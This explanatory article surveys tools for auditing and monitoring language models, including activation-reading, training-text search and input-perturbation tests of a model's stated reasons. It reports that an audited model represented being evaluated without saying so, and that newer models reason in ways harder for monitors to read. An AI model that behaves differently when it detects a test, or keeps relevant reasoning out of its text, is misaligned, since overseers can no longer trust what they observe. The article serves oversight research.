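Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its text. This matters to an auditor because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes that Anthropic's earlier work on the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the influences on his team's change of direction.

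Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A false detail in a description might mislead an investigator, who has time to check it, but a monitor has to work on a vast number of conversations, most of which nobody will examine.

The laboratory is still improving other ways of reading activations. Its Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer tends to make the model produce later, by averaging the layer's effect on the output over many positions in many texts. Some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) therefore group similar activations, calculate a separate average for each group and learn to ignore the groups that give poor results. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps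 in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Tracing behaviour to training text

An investigator who knows what a model represented may still want to know where it learned the behavior. Training-data attribution addresses this question directly, but applying it to all of a large model's training text takes too much computation.

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data of the institute's open models. Someone who finds a false claim in an answer can look up documents that contain it. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and the search misses documents that make the same claim in different words. The tool also requires the training text, which most laboratories don't publish.

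Reading a model's activations can sometimes make up for missing training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data. But to correct the behaviour at its source, the laboratory would still have to find the training examples that caused it, remove or counterbalance them, and retrain the model.

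### Working through an interface

Most developers who build on these models can access them only through an interface, so they can't use methods that need activations. They can change the prompt, test the result, and read the explanations the model generates.

Developers who can use a model only through an interface may lose little in controlling its behaviour. In *AxBench*, prompting was the best method for steering and close to the best for detection, and a developer can do both through an interface. The main disadvantage is cost. A developer who wants to check every message for misuse has to pay for a second language model to read it, whereas a laboratory can run a probe on activations it already has.

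Explaining behaviour is harder. The model's written reasoning is easy to read and often informative about tasks too complex for the model to solve without writing out the steps. But the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can represent something relevant and leave it out of the text. The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the laboratories' own measurements, though neither company gains from reporting that its newer model is harder to monitor.

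Developers can test a model's stated reason by changing the input. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and gives low income as the reason. The developer can raise the income, leave everything else the same and run the prompt several times, because the answers may vary. If the model still recommends refusal, income was probably not decisive. The developer can also change a detail missing from the stated reason, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the recommendation changes. LIME uses the same principle. These tests give evidence about which parts of the input matter without relying on the model's own explanation.

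Developers can also study an open model in place of the closed one. This is risky for explaining a particular answer, since the two models may have reached it differently. It makes more sense for checking data, because the fault Smith and colleagues found was in the prompts and would have been there with any model. A developer about to fine-tune a closed model on customer conversations could run them through an open model first and look for irrelevant differences between groups of examples, such as all the questions being in one group.
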